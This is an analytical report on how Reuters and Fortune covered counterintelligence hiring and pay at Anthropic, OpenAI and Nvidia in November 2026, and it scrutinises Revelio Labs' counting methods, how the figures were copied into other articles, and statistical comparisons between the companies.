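# Counterintelligence hiring and pay at AI companies: the Revelio Labs figures of November 2026

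## What Reuters and Fortune reported

Counterintelligence means detecting and stopping spying on an organisation, including outsiders' recruitment of its staff. Governments and some companies with valuable secrets have employed specialists in it for generations, but AI companies started late. Their secrets include chip designs, training code, and model weights, the very large set of numbers that make up a finished model. A rival who copied the weights could run the model without paying to develop it.

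On 12 November 2026, the news agency Reuters published "Help wanted: AI firms court ex-spies as Nvidia drama spotlights security risks". Reuters had counted the people three companies had hired for counterintelligence: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Nvidia, which designs the chips on which many such models run. The data came from Revelio Labs, a US firm that builds workforce statistics from online professional profiles, job advertisements and other public records. Its figures are therefore outside estimates and may differ from the companies' own personnel records.

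The business magazine Fortune repeated the counts on 14 November in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). The table gives the counts as printed there.

| Company | Hires in 2024 | Hires in 2025 | Hires in 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | – | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | – | – | 16 |

A dash means Ma gave no number for that year, so OpenAI, for example, may or may not have hired anyone for counterintelligence in 2024. Nvidia has a figure for only one year, which is too few to show a trend. The 2024 and 2025 columns cover full years, but the last column ends no later than the second week of November, when Reuters published.

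These figures count people who started a job. A company's total may differ from the size of its counterintelligence team because some hires may have since left and other team members may have joined before 2024. Anthropic's row, for example, adds up to 56 hires over nearly three years, but the company could have had fewer or more such staff in November 2026.

Ma introduced the Nvidia figure with the words "Despite the Nvidia scandal", meaning the affair that had just led to the departure of the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had admitted to the relationship only the weekend before, so practically all of the 16 people must have already been working at Nvidia when the scandal broke. Their number therefore doesn't measure how Nvidia responded to it, though Ma's phrase could lead a reader to think they were hired afterwards.

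Ma wrote that most salaries for counterintelligence roles at firms like these range from $200,000 to $500,000. The article's headline, which has companies paying "former spooks $500,000", gives only the top of that range, and readers who see nothing else would mistake it for typical pay. Because Ma wrote "most", some salaries may fall above or below the range, and Ma gave no average or median to show what a typical job pays.

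The headline's claim that counterintelligence "may be" the hottest job in AI is harder to check, because Ma did not compare it with the same companies' hiring for other kinds of work. By these counts, the three companies together hired 71 people for counterintelligence in 2026. The article's only other support is the opinion of Christopher Falkenberg, a former US Secret Service agent who is now president of Insite Risk Management. Falkenberg told Reuters that AI firms had "snapped up a lot of security talent" and that demand exceeded the supply of people with relevant experience. He is well placed to notice a shortage, though he also has some commercial interest in there being one.

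### Counterintelligence, insider risk and threat intelligence

News reports on this hiring use three terms almost interchangeably, though the jobs behind them differ a good deal.

Counterintelligence staff teach employees to recognise a suspicious sequence of steps, each innocent on its own, and try to find out who the person making the approach really works for. For example, a consultant might meet an engineer at a trade fair, suggest a drink, ask for an introduction to the engineer's boss, and then propose keeping the friendship between the two of them. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quoted, listed much the same warning signs: a relationship that moves unusually quickly, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep secrets. He said such approaches rarely begin with a request for company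 secrets.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a Financial Times report that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching the company's own staff. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access leaks, steals or sabotages, willingly or under pressure. For example, a pharmacy assistant with a key to the medicine cabinet might take painkillers home for himself or because a creditor has threatened him. A stronger lock wouldn't stop him, so managing insider risk is largely a matter of deciding who gets access and noticing when someone uses it oddly.

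Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, which Constantin also quoted, shows how insider risk and spying overlap. The company wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join. An outside spy who applies under a false identity becomes an insider on the first day of work, and the same investigator might well handle the case before and after that point.

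Threat intelligence is the study of hostile groups and their methods to predict or detect attacks. In a company, those groups are mostly hackers. Analysts follow what a group has done elsewhere, take apart its malicious software and fake login pages, and write rules that set off an alarm when the same methods appear on their own network. They can do all this without interviewing colleagues, which insider-risk investigators routinely have to do.

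Ma's examples of current openings, attributed to Reuters, included an investigator's post at OpenAI that listed counterintelligence among the skills and a threat-intelligence engineer's post at Anthropic. So Ma treats counterintelligence and threat intelligence as one field. Ma did not say whether Anthropic's 33 hires include people who only study hacking groups or only watch for leaks by staff. If they do, a stricter definition of "counterintelligence" would give a smaller number, possibly a much smaller one. If OpenAI and Anthropic use different titles for similar jobs, that may also explain part of the gap between their figures of 33 and 22.

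### From Revelio Labs to Fortune

Reuters compiled the figures from Revelio Labs data, and Fortune repeated them with a link to the Reuters article. The hire counts in the table come from Fortune's article.

Fortune's word "compiled" doesn't make clear how Reuters arrived at the counts. Revelio may have supplied a ready-made counterintelligence category, in which case the counts depend on how Revelio classifies jobs from their titles or descriptions. Or the reporters may have searched a larger set of records for titles that seemed to fit. The two methods could produce quite different totals from the same data. Ma credited the pay range to Revelio alone and only the counts to Revelio data compiled by Reuters, but this difference may just be a matter of wording.

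Some evidence from outside Fortune supports the pay range. Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ కంపెనీల్లో వారికి 5 కోట్లు*, a Telugu-language article on the Indian site Gulte, gave the same $200,000 to $500,000 late on 13 November, about a day before Fortune's article appeared. Kumar named neither Reuters nor Revelio but, unlike Ma, reported that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, wanted officers with at least ten years of counter-espionage experience, and that spies strike up acquaintances in coffee shops and gyms. Kumar cannot have taken any of this from Fortune and most likely took it from the Reuters article or a copy of it. The range was therefore probably in the Reuters text, and Ma probably reported it faithfully. Kumar gave no hire counts, so the Gulte article cannot be used to check those.

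Two cases had put corporate spying in the news that week, which explains the timing. Huang had just resigned over a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of spying for China, which China denied. A month earlier, US authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a company conference room. In *Bodyguards aren't enough*, published in Fortune on 15 November, Tuddenham (2026) cited both cases to argue that chief executives need counterintelligence training.

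The figures appeared in several places that month, but they all came from one data set. If Revelio's classification was too generous, every article that carried the numbers was wrong by the same amount. The Financial Times report that Constantin summarised on 24 November drew on people familiar with the companies' plans and on statements from the companies, and Constantin's summary has no Revelio figures. The report supports the general claim that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from intelligence agencies, but it doesn't help establish whether Anthropic hired 33 such people or 15.

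### Errors in the copies

Nine days after Fortune's report, the Chinese business site Huxiu carried a long article on the same hiring, republished from a channel on the messaging app WeChat. 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) (roughly, "A million a year: Silicon Valley giants rush to hire mole-hunters") opens with a list of key points, the first of which is that Anthropic's hiring rose from nine in 2023 to 33 in 2026. The body gives 33 for "this year", 14 for "last year" and nine for "the year before last". In November 2026 the year before last was 2024, so the body matches Fortune's figures and the key point gives the wrong year.

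The error probably arose because the body text gives no calendar years for Anthropic's counts, so whoever wrote the key points had to work them out. "The year before last" would mean 2023 if the writer thought the current year was 2025. The error makes the growth look slower. A rise from nine to 33 over two years means that hiring nearly doubled each year, while the same rise over three years means growth of a little over 50 percent a year. The key point also omits the 14 hires of 2025, the one number that would have alerted a reader to the wrong year.

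Huxiu also differed from Fortune in ways that are less clearly errors. It called the work 反内鬼, literally "against the ghosts inside", an idiom for rooting out traitors in one's own ranks, which is closer to insider risk than to counterintelligence. It counted Anthropic's threat-intelligence engineers among the mole-hunters, while correctly describing their job as outward-facing. Its word for the hiring, 招聘, can refer either to people recruited or to positions advertised. One job posting may lead to one hire, several or none, so a reader who understood the passage as "33 vacancies" would have a different fact from the one Fortune printed.

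Falkenberg's remark also changed. In Ma's article he said that the AI firms had snapped up a lot of talent and that there were too few experienced people. In Huxiu's version he said that OpenAI and Anthropic still could not find anyone to hire. That is a stronger claim than the one Fortune quoted, and it is hard to reconcile with a count of 55 people the two companies had recruited that year.

Kumar's headline gives a figure of five crore rupees (50 million), but the article gives 4.5 crore as the top of the range. Neither the Telugu nor the Chinese article mentions Nvidia's 16 hires, so a single sentence by Ma is the only support for that figure in the table.

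## How Revelio Labs counts hires

The accuracy of Revelio Labs' figure of 33 counterintelligence hires at Anthropic in 2026 depends on how the firm turns web profiles into statistics. It has published two general accounts of its method. *Methodologies* explains how it builds its workforce data, and *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) covers its monthly figures on the whole US labour market. Neither mentions counterintelligence, but they explain the usual steps between a person's profile and a published number. Several of those steps probably work less well for former intelligence officers than for accountants.

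### From profile to count

Revelio Labs counts hires using online professional profiles from sites such as LinkedIn, where people list their employers, job titles, dates and skills. The collection covers more than 1.1 billion profiles and 4.5 million companies, according to *Revelio Labs*, a catalogue page from WRDS, a data service at the University of Pennsylvania. Job advertisements are collected separately from over 350,000 company websites and the major job boards, according to the University of Toronto's *Understanding the Revelio Labs Datasets*. A Revelio figure for Anthropic's hires therefore reflects what employees wrote about themselves and may leave out those who didn't post anything.

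Revelio first removes fake accounts and merges duplicates. Its filter for fakes checks for signs such as oddly few connections for the person's seniority, inactivity and missing dates. To find duplicates, the software groups profiles that share details such as name and education, scores their similarity, and merges those above a threshold. A former intelligence officer's account might well look fake, because someone who spent twenty years at the CIA could have a new account, hardly any connections and a work history full of gaps. Neither document gives the share of real people whom the filter removes by mistake.

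People write the same employer's name in different ways (such as "BofA" for Bank of America), so the software then assigns each job to a company. By default, Revelio counts a subsidiary's staff with the parent's. This step probably causes few problems for Anthropic and OpenAI, but Nvidia has bought other companies, and its figure could include security staff who joined one of them.

Role classification, which decides what kind of job a record belongs to, matters most for a count like this one. Revelio's software analyses descriptions of what people do at work and maps job titles so that those with similar activities are close together. An "Apple Genius", who works in an Apple shop, ends up near a "retail sales associate" at H&M, although the titles have no words in common. The software drops words such as "senior" and estimates rank separately, on a seven-step scale, from the job, the person's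 career and their age. It sorts the titles into about 17,000 roles, then combines those into broader groups, with ten at the broadest level.

Because many job titles are vague, the software also uses each person's skills, job descriptions, earlier titles and connections. In Revelio's example, it classifies a "manager" who used to develop software and knows many technical staff as a technical manager. It might likewise classify a "security lead" at OpenAI who spent ten years catching spies at the FBI as a counterintelligence specialist, even if the new job is running the office badge system. AI companies are recruiting people with this sort of background, so this error could be fairly common in the count.

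Revelio Labs then weights the profiles to account for people who don't have one. Its *Company Overview* names unrepresentative data as one of the two main problems with public workforce records, along with inconsistent job titles. If 90 percent of US engineers have a profile, Revelio counts each profile as 1.1 engineers, and if only 25 percent of German nurses have one, it counts each as four nurses. For its public statistics, Revelio also corrects the figures for individual companies by comparing the number of staff with profiles to an outside figure, such as the headcount in a company's annual report. Nvidia files such reports, but Anthropic only applied for a stock-market listing in autumn 2026, so Revelio probably had less to check Anthropic's profiles against.

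Weights for a whole occupation can't correct for a small speciality whose members are less likely to have profiles. Suppose that 80 percent of all security staff have profiles, so that each visible one counts as 1.25 people, but that only 40 percent of counterintelligence staff do. If a company hired ten counterintelligence staff, four would be visible and Revelio would count five.

Recent hires can also be missing from the data because people can be slow to update their profiles after changing jobs, and Revelio's data suppliers collect each profile only from time to time. Revelio compares old snapshots of a company's workforce with later ones to see how many hires typically appear late, then adds an estimate of the missing hires for recent months. Without this correction, the 2026 counts would be too low compared with those for 2024 and 2025, since most people hired in those earlier years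 have had time to update their profiles. The correction would also make part of each 2026 count a prediction from past patterns, which may be a poor guide at companies that grow this quickly.

Revelio Labs' standard workforce files run to the end of the previous month, according to its field definitions. If Reuters used those files for its article of 12 November, as is likely, the 2026 counts cover ten months at most.

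Revelio also estimates pay, using a model that predicts each person's base salary from their job title, seniority, company, location, time at the company and the year. Revelio trains the model on visa applications, self-reported salaries and job advertisements. Where it has no salary data for a company, it infers salaries from those at the companies that staff come from and leave for. A second model predicts the ratio of total compensation to base salary. Visa applications are unlikely to help much in estimating counterintelligence pay, because jobs that need a US security clearance normally go to US citizens.

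For its public statistics, Revelio simply uses advertised salaries, which appear in 37 percent of US postings. It takes the midpoint of any range and notes that people often negotiate higher pay than advertised. The range of $200,000 to $500,000 that Ma printed could have come from the model or directly from advertisements.

Ma's article doesn't show which of these steps the counterintelligence counts went through, but they are whole numbers, which is a small clue. Revelio Labs explains in its notes for data users that its counts and arrivals are decimals because they are corrected for missing profiles and late updates. Either someone rounded the results or Reuters used a plain tally of profiles. A plain tally seems likelier for such a small group, because a reporter who wants to know how many people Anthropic hired has little use for a fractional count. If so, the counts don't include these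 corrections.

The geographical scope is also unclear. Revelio's commercial data are worldwide, but its public statistics exclude anyone who reports a location outside the US. The public statistics also exclude freelancers and the self-employed, so they would not count a retired CIA officer who advises OpenAI as an independent consultant.

### How well the data match official statistics

Revelio has tested its public statistics against those of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics* (2025) describes a sample of about 104 million profiles, or roughly 65 percent of the US workforce. It compares this with an estimated 27 percent for the Bureau's survey of employers and 0.03 percent for its survey of households.

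The main test compares monthly changes in total US employment in Revelio's figures with those in the employer survey. Revelio gives the correlation between the two as 0.74 in one passage and 0.80 in another, without explaining the difference. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two series move in perfect proportion, and 0 that they have no linear relation. Even the lower figure is above the correlations with the same survey for the payroll company ADP's estimates (0.70) and the government's own household survey (0.31). Revelio also reports that its later revisions are about half the size of the official ones.

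Revelio's data matches the official figures less well on hiring, which is closer to what Reuters counted. Revelio's hiring rate and the official one both fell by roughly 30 percent after January 2022, but the official rate largely stabilised from mid-2024, while Revelio's kept falling through 2025. Revelio's rate is also consistently lower, partly because the government counts seasonal and short-term jobs that people seldom put on a profile. That difference matters less for AI companies, whose security staff mostly have permanent jobs.

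For pay, Revelio reports a correlation of 0.91 between average advertised salaries and average earnings. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both series rose over the period, and two series that rise together will be highly correlated even if most of their monthly movements differ.

These results make it reasonable to trust Revelio on broad trends in the US labour market, but they are weak evidence of its accuracy for a group of 33 people. Many errors cancel out in a national total: if the software files some auditors as accountants and some accountants as auditors, the number of finance staff stays the same. Errors can't be relied on to cancel out in a count of one small speciality at one company. Revelio itself publishes its national figures only for broad occupational groups, to limit the effect of mistakes in the finer categories. The official scheme puts information-security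 analysts under computer occupations and private investigators under protective services, so the counterintelligence staff Reuters reported on would be spread over at least two groups of millions of people. The software could misclassify all of them without visibly changing the correlations.

### Hires or job postings

Revelio sells data on both new hires and job advertisements, and some articles repeating the Reuters figures don't clearly distinguish the two. For instance, the introduction to the Chinese article from 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) describes a surge in "positions", which suggests job openings.

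The difference could be large. Revelio notes that a posting may be a "ghost" vacancy, which the company never means to fill. Its software merges duplicate postings only if they have the same employer, role and city and were online at about the same time. If OpenAI advertised one investigator's job in both San Francisco and Washington, that would make two records, and taking an advertisement down and reposting it a month later would add another. Companies probably repost hard-to-fill jobs more often, so a count of postings could rise because a company was failing to hire.

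Ma almost certainly meant hires. Ma's article reports that Anthropic hired "33 employees" and Nvidia hired "16 people", and it lists current vacancies separately, as a sign that companies want more staff. The Chinese article is a later retelling that contains errors, so its wording carries less weight. Nothing in Ma's text suggests that a writer mistook job postings for hires, though this is possible.

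If the counts use Revelio's usual definition of a hire, they also exclude transfers within a company. Revelio counts only people who join from outside. Anthropic could double its counterintelligence team by moving software engineers into it, and the count wouldn't change.

### What counts as counterintelligence

Ma wrote of "counterintelligence functions" without defining them. Revelio may have defined them in a report that 虎嗅网 cites for the remark that leading AI companies began recruiting for such posts only recently, but 虎嗅网 gives neither the report's title nor the rule behind the category. Revelio also offers to build new job categories on request, so it could have made one for Reuters. Someone at Revelio or Reuters had to choose a rule for which jobs to count, and the obvious options would include quite different people.

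Searching job titles for "counterintelligence" would produce few mistakes but would probably also find very few people. It would miss whoever fills OpenAI's current vacancy for a "senior global security investigator" or the "internal risk investigator" job that Anthropic has advertised. Adding "investigator" and "threat intelligence" to the search would find them, but it would also count people who investigate expense fraud or study ransomware gangs.

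A search of listed skills would be more likely to find the person hired for the OpenAI job, since the advertisement lists counterintelligence as a key skill and a successful applicant would probably list it too. But people often leave old skills on their profiles. The American Prospect, a US political magazine, reports that Anthropic has been hiring for "national security sales" positions. A former army counterintelligence officer who took one of those jobs might still list the skill, and the search would then count a salesperson as a counterintelligence hire.

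The third option is to count everyone who used to work for an agency such as the CIA, the FBI or the National Security Agency (NSA). This would include the same salesperson and any NSA mathematician who now trains models. It might include David Cohen and Dave Luber, the former intelligence officials on Anthropic's national security advisory council, if they list the council as a job. It would leave out an investigator who learned the trade at a bank.

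The size of the counts suggests that Revelio used a broad rule. Anthropic's advertisements for counterintelligence work use other words for it, so it seems unlikely that 33 people joined the company in ten months with "counterintelligence" in their titles. Revelio may well have combined titles, skills and job descriptions, as its classification normally does.

### Errors in both directions

Counterintelligence staff have good reason to stay off LinkedIn, because a foreign intelligence service can use public profiles to work out whom to avoid or approach. Some former officers also have to keep parts of their careers secret, and others list their employer as "a technology company" or their job as "security". All of this lowers the count, probably by more than for most other jobs at the same companies.

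A broad rule raises the count again because it can include people who do other kinds of security work. AI companies employ people who investigate the misuse of their products, for example by hackers who use a chatbot to write malicious software. These investigators might have come from an intelligence agency and might well mention "state-backed threat actors" on their profiles, just as a counterintelligence officer would. But they study customers and do not look for spies among the staff. A broad rule could also include people who watch for threats of violence. The American Prospect describes an increase in Anthropic's monitoring of domestic opponents for threats, which is security work but has nothing to do with stolen secrets.

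Even a good classifier can include many people who do other jobs, because counterintelligence staff are so rare. Suppose a company hires 3,000 people in a year, 30 of them for counterintelligence, and the classifier flags 80 percent of those 30 and only 0.5 percent of everyone else. It finds 24 of the counterintelligence hires but also wrongly flags about 15 other people, so it reports about 39 counterintelligence hires.

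The result depends heavily on the rate of wrong flags, as the table shows for the same company.

| Share of other hires wrongly flagged | Reported count | Correct hires in the count | Share of the count that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27 | 24 | 89% |
| 0.2% | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 0.5% | 39 | 24 | 62% |
| 1% | 54 | 24 | 45% |

At 0.2 percent, the reported total is right, but only because the six people the classifier missed balance the six it wrongly included. Revelio's two method documents give no error rates for role classification, so it isn't possible to tell which row is closest to the real data.

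Missing profiles can hide the problem further. Suppose that only half of the 30 have a profile, while everyone else at the company has one. The classifier then correctly flags 12 of those 15 and still wrongly flags 15 other people. Its count of 27 is close to the true 30, although more than half of the people counted don't work in counterintelligence.

Wrong flags can also make counterintelligence hiring appear to grow when it hasn't. If the company hires 6,000 people the next year, again with 30 for counterintelligence, the same classifier flags 54 people instead of 39, assuming everyone is visible and the rate of wrong flags is still 0.5 percent. This rise of nearly 40 percent comes entirely from the larger number of other hires. A fast-growing AI company could show this pattern without any change in its security policy.

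The counts are small enough that one person could read the few dozen profiles in an afternoon and remove the salespeople and misuse investigators. Ma doesn't mention whether anyone at Reuters or Revelio did this. If someone did, most of the wrong inclusions would be gone, and the counts would be too low because they would still omit people who have no profile.

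## What the counts show about Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia

Counterintelligence hiring very probably rose, and at face value the counts show it more than doubling within a year. They also put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and Nvidia, though its lead over OpenAI is less certain than the rise in hiring. There is little evidence that AI companies now put a larger share of their effort into catching spies, because the companies themselves were growing so fast.

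### The rise from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's count rose from 14 hires in 2025 to 33 in 2026, and OpenAI's rose from nine to 22. Both counts grew by a factor of about 2.4. Anthropic's had grown by a factor of about 1.6 the year before, from nine to 14.

These ratios are a little too low because the 2026 counts cover only part of the year. If the data run to 12 November, the date of the Reuters report, they cover 316 of 365 days. If hiring continued at the same pace, Anthropic would reach about 38 hires by year-end, OpenAI 25 and Nvidia 18. The ratios would then be 2.7 for Anthropic and 2.8 for OpenAI.

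Ma gives no cut-off date for the data, and a date earlier than the one assumed here would raise these estimates. If the data stopped at the end of October, as Revelio's standard files would have, the full-year totals would be about 40, 26 and 19. If the data stopped at the end of September, they would be about 44, 29 and 21. All of these figures assume a steady pace of hiring, and Nvidia may well have sped up its hiring after Huang resigned.

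### Whether chance could explain it

Counts this small can change a good deal by chance. For example, a candidate whose background check takes a month longer than usual might start in January instead of December and be counted in the following year.

If Anthropic's underlying rate of hiring was the same in 2025 and 2026, each of its 47 hires over the two years was equally likely to fall in either year, like a coin toss. A split of 33 to 14 or a more uneven one, in either direction, would then come up about 0.8 percent of the time (p = 0.008). A low p means that luck alone would rarely produce such a difference, and many researchers use 0.05 as a rough threshold. The table gives the results of the same test for other pairs of counts.

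| Comparison | Counts | p |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | 9 and 14 | 0.4 |
| Anthropic, 2025 and 2026 | 14 and 33 | 0.008 |
| OpenAI, 2025 and 2026 | 9 and 22 | 0.03 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | 33 and 22 | 0.2 |
| OpenAI and Nvidia, 2026 | 22 and 16 | 0.4 |
| Anthropic and Nvidia, 2026 | 33 and 16 | 0.02 |

Anthropic's rise in 2026 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and OpenAI's is somewhat less clear. The coin tosses treat 2026 as a complete year. Allowing for the missing weeks strengthens the evidence for a real increase, lowering p to about 0.002 for Anthropic and 0.01 for OpenAI. Anthropic's smaller rise in 2025 could easily be due to chance.

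The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. The 95 percent range for the true increase from 2025 to 2026, again treating 2026 as complete, is about 1.3 to 4.4 times for Anthropic and 1.1 to 5.3 times for OpenAI. Both companies' counts rose 2.4 times, but these ranges are too wide to show that their hiring grew at the same rate.

The test also assumes that each hire is independent, which is doubtful. A new head of investigations might get the budget for a team of six and bring in former colleagues. If Anthropic always hired in pairs, there would be about 16 pairs in 2026 and seven in 2025, and p would rise to about 0.09.

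Reuters may also have chosen these companies because their figures had risen. If its reporters had checked ten companies whose hiring was steady, the chance that at least one showed a change as unlikely as OpenAI's would be about one in four. This is less of a worry than it would be with obscure companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI are among the first that anyone writing about this subject would check, and both showed a large increase.

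A low p also does nothing to rule out classification errors, which may have grown along with the companies' total hiring.

### Growth compared with company size

Anthropic grew more than fivefold in 21 months, from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes both figures from the company's stock-market filing. A company growing this fast will also hire more people in other roles, such as recruiting and accounting, so a rise in counterintelligence hires shows a change in priorities only if it outpaces the company's overall growth.

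The filing's two figures include none for 2025, so a year-by-year comparison has to use Revelio Labs' quarterly estimates. These come from *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026) and two companion pages, *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* (2026) and *How many employees does NVIDIA have?* (2026). The table uses the headcount in June, since hires accumulate over the whole year. For 2026, it uses the full-year hiring estimates given above and scales up staff growth from the first half of the year in the same way.

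| Company and year | Counterintelligence hires | Employees in June | Hires per 1,000 employees | Net growth in staff over the year | Hires as a share of net growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2024 | 9 | 1,026 | 8.8 | 612 | 1.5% |
| Anthropic 2025 | 14 | 1,929 | 7.3 | 1,793 | 0.8% |
| Anthropic 2026 | 38 | 4,747 | 8.0 | 3,250 | 1.2% |
| OpenAI 2025 | 9 | 5,687 | 1.6 | 2,725 | 0.3% |
| OpenAI 2026 | 25 | 10,021 | 2.5 | 5,200 | 0.5% |
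| Nvidia 2026 | 18 | 47,771 | 0.4 | 10,100 | 0.2% |

Anthropic's counterintelligence hiring grew roughly in line with its headcount, which rose about 2.5-fold between June 2025 and June 2026. Its counterintelligence hires rose about 2.7-fold on the full-year estimate. It made no more of these hires per 1,000 employees in 2026 than in 2024, when the company was less than a quarter of the size.

OpenAI's counterintelligence hires grew faster than its staff over the same period, by 2.8 times compared with about 1.8 times. But the counts are too small to show that this was more than luck. When the test accounts for staff growth, it gives a p of about 0.3 for OpenAI. For Anthropic it gives about 0.9, so the small difference between its two rates is just what luck would produce.

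Revelio's headcounts for Anthropic are too high for the early years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024 that the team had grown from about 300 to 950 in less than a year, according to Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles. Revelio counts 729 people at the end of 2023 and 1,341 at the end of 2024, about 400 too many each time. Some of the surplus may be people who never worked there. Revelio lists 133 Anthropic employees in sub-Saharan Africa, with a median salary of $14,000, who are more likely to be contractors, or people who wrongly name Anthropic as their employer, than regular staff.

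If Revelio still overcounted Anthropic's staff by 400 in 2025 and 2026, the staff grew by a factor of about 2.8 between June 2025 and June 2026, slightly more than counterintelligence hires did. Anthropic would then have had about 14 counterintelligence hires per 1,000 employees in 2024, nine in 2025 and nine in 2026. The correction makes it even harder to argue that Anthropic shifted its effort towards counterintelligence in 2026.

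A share of all hires would be a better measure than a share of net growth, which leaves out people who replaced leavers. Revelio's public pages don't include its hiring and departure rates, but Nvidia's own figures allow an estimate. The company had 36,000 employees in January 2025, according to Stock Analysis' data page *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2026). A year later it had 42,000 and annual staff turnover of 3.7 percent, according to its sustainability report (NVIDIA, 2026). It therefore grew by 6,000 people and replaced about 1,400 leavers, so it hired about 7,400 people that year. Revelio's headcounts for Nvidia are within 5 percent of the company's own.

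The same report gives average turnover in the technology industry as 21.9 percent. If Anthropic and OpenAI both lost people at that rate, counterintelligence made up about 1.1 percent of Anthropic's hires in 2024, 0.6 percent in 2025 and 0.9 percent in 2026. Its share of OpenAI's hires was about 0.2 percent in 2025 and 0.3 percent in 2026. On these estimates, the share rose at both companies in 2026, but Anthropic's remained below its 2024 level.

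Nvidia's low count also puts a rough limit on the classification errors. If Nvidia kept hiring at its pace from the first half of 2026, it hired about 10,000 people between January and 12 November. Even if all 16 of its counterintelligence hires were misclassified, the error rate would be only about 0.16 percent of hires. At that rate, Anthropic's count of 33 would include about six mistakes, too few to explain the rise from 14. The rate could be higher at AI developers, which probably hire proportionately more people who could be mistaken for counterintelligence staff, such as investigators of chatbot misuse.

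Counterintelligence hiring can also be compared with revenue. A thief's reward depends more on what the models are worth than on how many people work at the company, and Anthropic's revenue grew far faster than its staff. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports revenue of $4.6 billion for all of 2025 and $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, a 14-fold increase over the first half of 2025. By this measure, counterintelligence hiring fell far behind the value of the models it was meant to protect.

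### Whether Anthropic leads

Anthropic hired 11 more people for counterintelligence than OpenAI in 2026. If both companies had the same underlying hiring rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. The raw counts are therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic recruits more counterintelligence staff than OpenAI.

Anthropic's lead looks much larger relative to company size. It hired about eight people per 1,000 employees, compared with 2.5 at OpenAI, a difference that chance would almost never produce. But the comparison depends on Revelio's estimate that OpenAI has 10,021 employees, and other sources give about half as many.

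The technology news site The Information publishes an organisation chart called *OpenAI* with a rough count of the company's staff. The count was more than 3,000 in late November 2025 (Palazzolo and Muppidi, 2025), about 4,000 in January 2026 (Palazzolo and Muppidi, 2026) and about 4,500 in July 2026 (Palazzolo, 2026). Revelio counts 7,457 in North America alone, so foreign contractors can't account for the difference.

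The July figure may be out of date. OpenAI planned to almost double its headcount in 2026 (Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*), from 4,500 people in March to 8,000 by the end of the year (Longterm Wiki, 2026, *OpenAI — Headcount*). If hiring was close to schedule, OpenAI had well over 4,500 employees by July. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, warns that a staff count may already be months old when it is reported.

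With 4,500 employees, OpenAI's rate for 2026 would be about 5.6 hires per 1,000, and the gap with Anthropic would again be small enough to be due to chance. There is still some reason to prefer Revelio's headcount, because if Revelio overcounts OpenAI's employees, it may also overcount its counterintelligence hires, and dividing one figure by the other would remove part of the error. This wouldn't help if the extra people are, for example, freelance data workers, who would raise the headcount without adding any investigators. Anthropic's rate is higher with either headcount, at somewhere between 1.4 and 3.2 times OpenAI's.

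Revelio's headcount page for OpenAI is for the "OpenAI Foundation", which Revelio classes as a financial services company. *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* (2025) lists 464 people at a second OpenAI entity. If Reuters counted hires at only one of the two, its figure of 22 could be too low.

Nvidia ranks third in both total counterintelligence hires and hires per employee, but it is much further behind per employee. Its 16 hires are about half of Anthropic's 33, while its rate per employee was about a twentieth of Anthropic's, a gap that no plausible correction to the headcounts would close. Nvidia would have needed some 380 counterintelligence hires in 2026 to match Anthropic's rate.

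This is weak evidence that Nvidia neglects the problem. Nvidia, founded in 1993, may have built up its security staff long before 2024, while Anthropic, founded in 2021, had to start from almost nothing. Nvidia's turnover is also low, at 3.7 percent. At that rate, a team of 100 would need only about four new people a year to stay the same size.

Small companies also tend to have higher rates for any job that requires a minimum number of people. A museum with one famous painting needs a guard day and night whether it has 20 other employees or 200. Anthropic has to protect its model weights from the same spies as a company ten times its size, so a high rate per employee doesn't necessarily mean it takes the threat more seriously.

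Neither Ma nor 虎嗅网 gives a count for Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI, and no other outlet appears to have published comparable figures for them. Google and Microsoft are far larger than Anthropic and could easily have hired more than 33 people for this work. Anthropic therefore ranks first of only three companies, and these figures can't establish its rank in the industry as a whole.

### Hires and team size

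A company's capacity to catch spies depends on the size of its team, which can differ a good deal from the number of people it has hired. If Anthropic's counterintelligence staff left at the industry's average rate of 21.9 percent a year, about 45 of the 56 people it had hired since the start of 2024 would still have been there in November 2026.

The difference matters most for Nvidia. Its 16 hires could have doubled a team of 16 or added a tenth to a team of 160, which would suggest very different priorities. Neither Ma's article nor Revelio's headcount page gives the size of the existing team.

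Companies can also contract this work out. If OpenAI paid a security consultancy to vet job applicants, the consultancy's investigators would not count as OpenAI hires. If OpenAI then ended the contract and hired ten of those investigators, its count would rise by ten even though the amount of vetting stayed the same. Some of the rise in 2026 could come from such changes, which a young company may well make once it has enough work to keep its own investigators busy.

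US military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, though some executives complain that the help is often one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*). A company that works closely with these investigators may need fewer investigators of its own.

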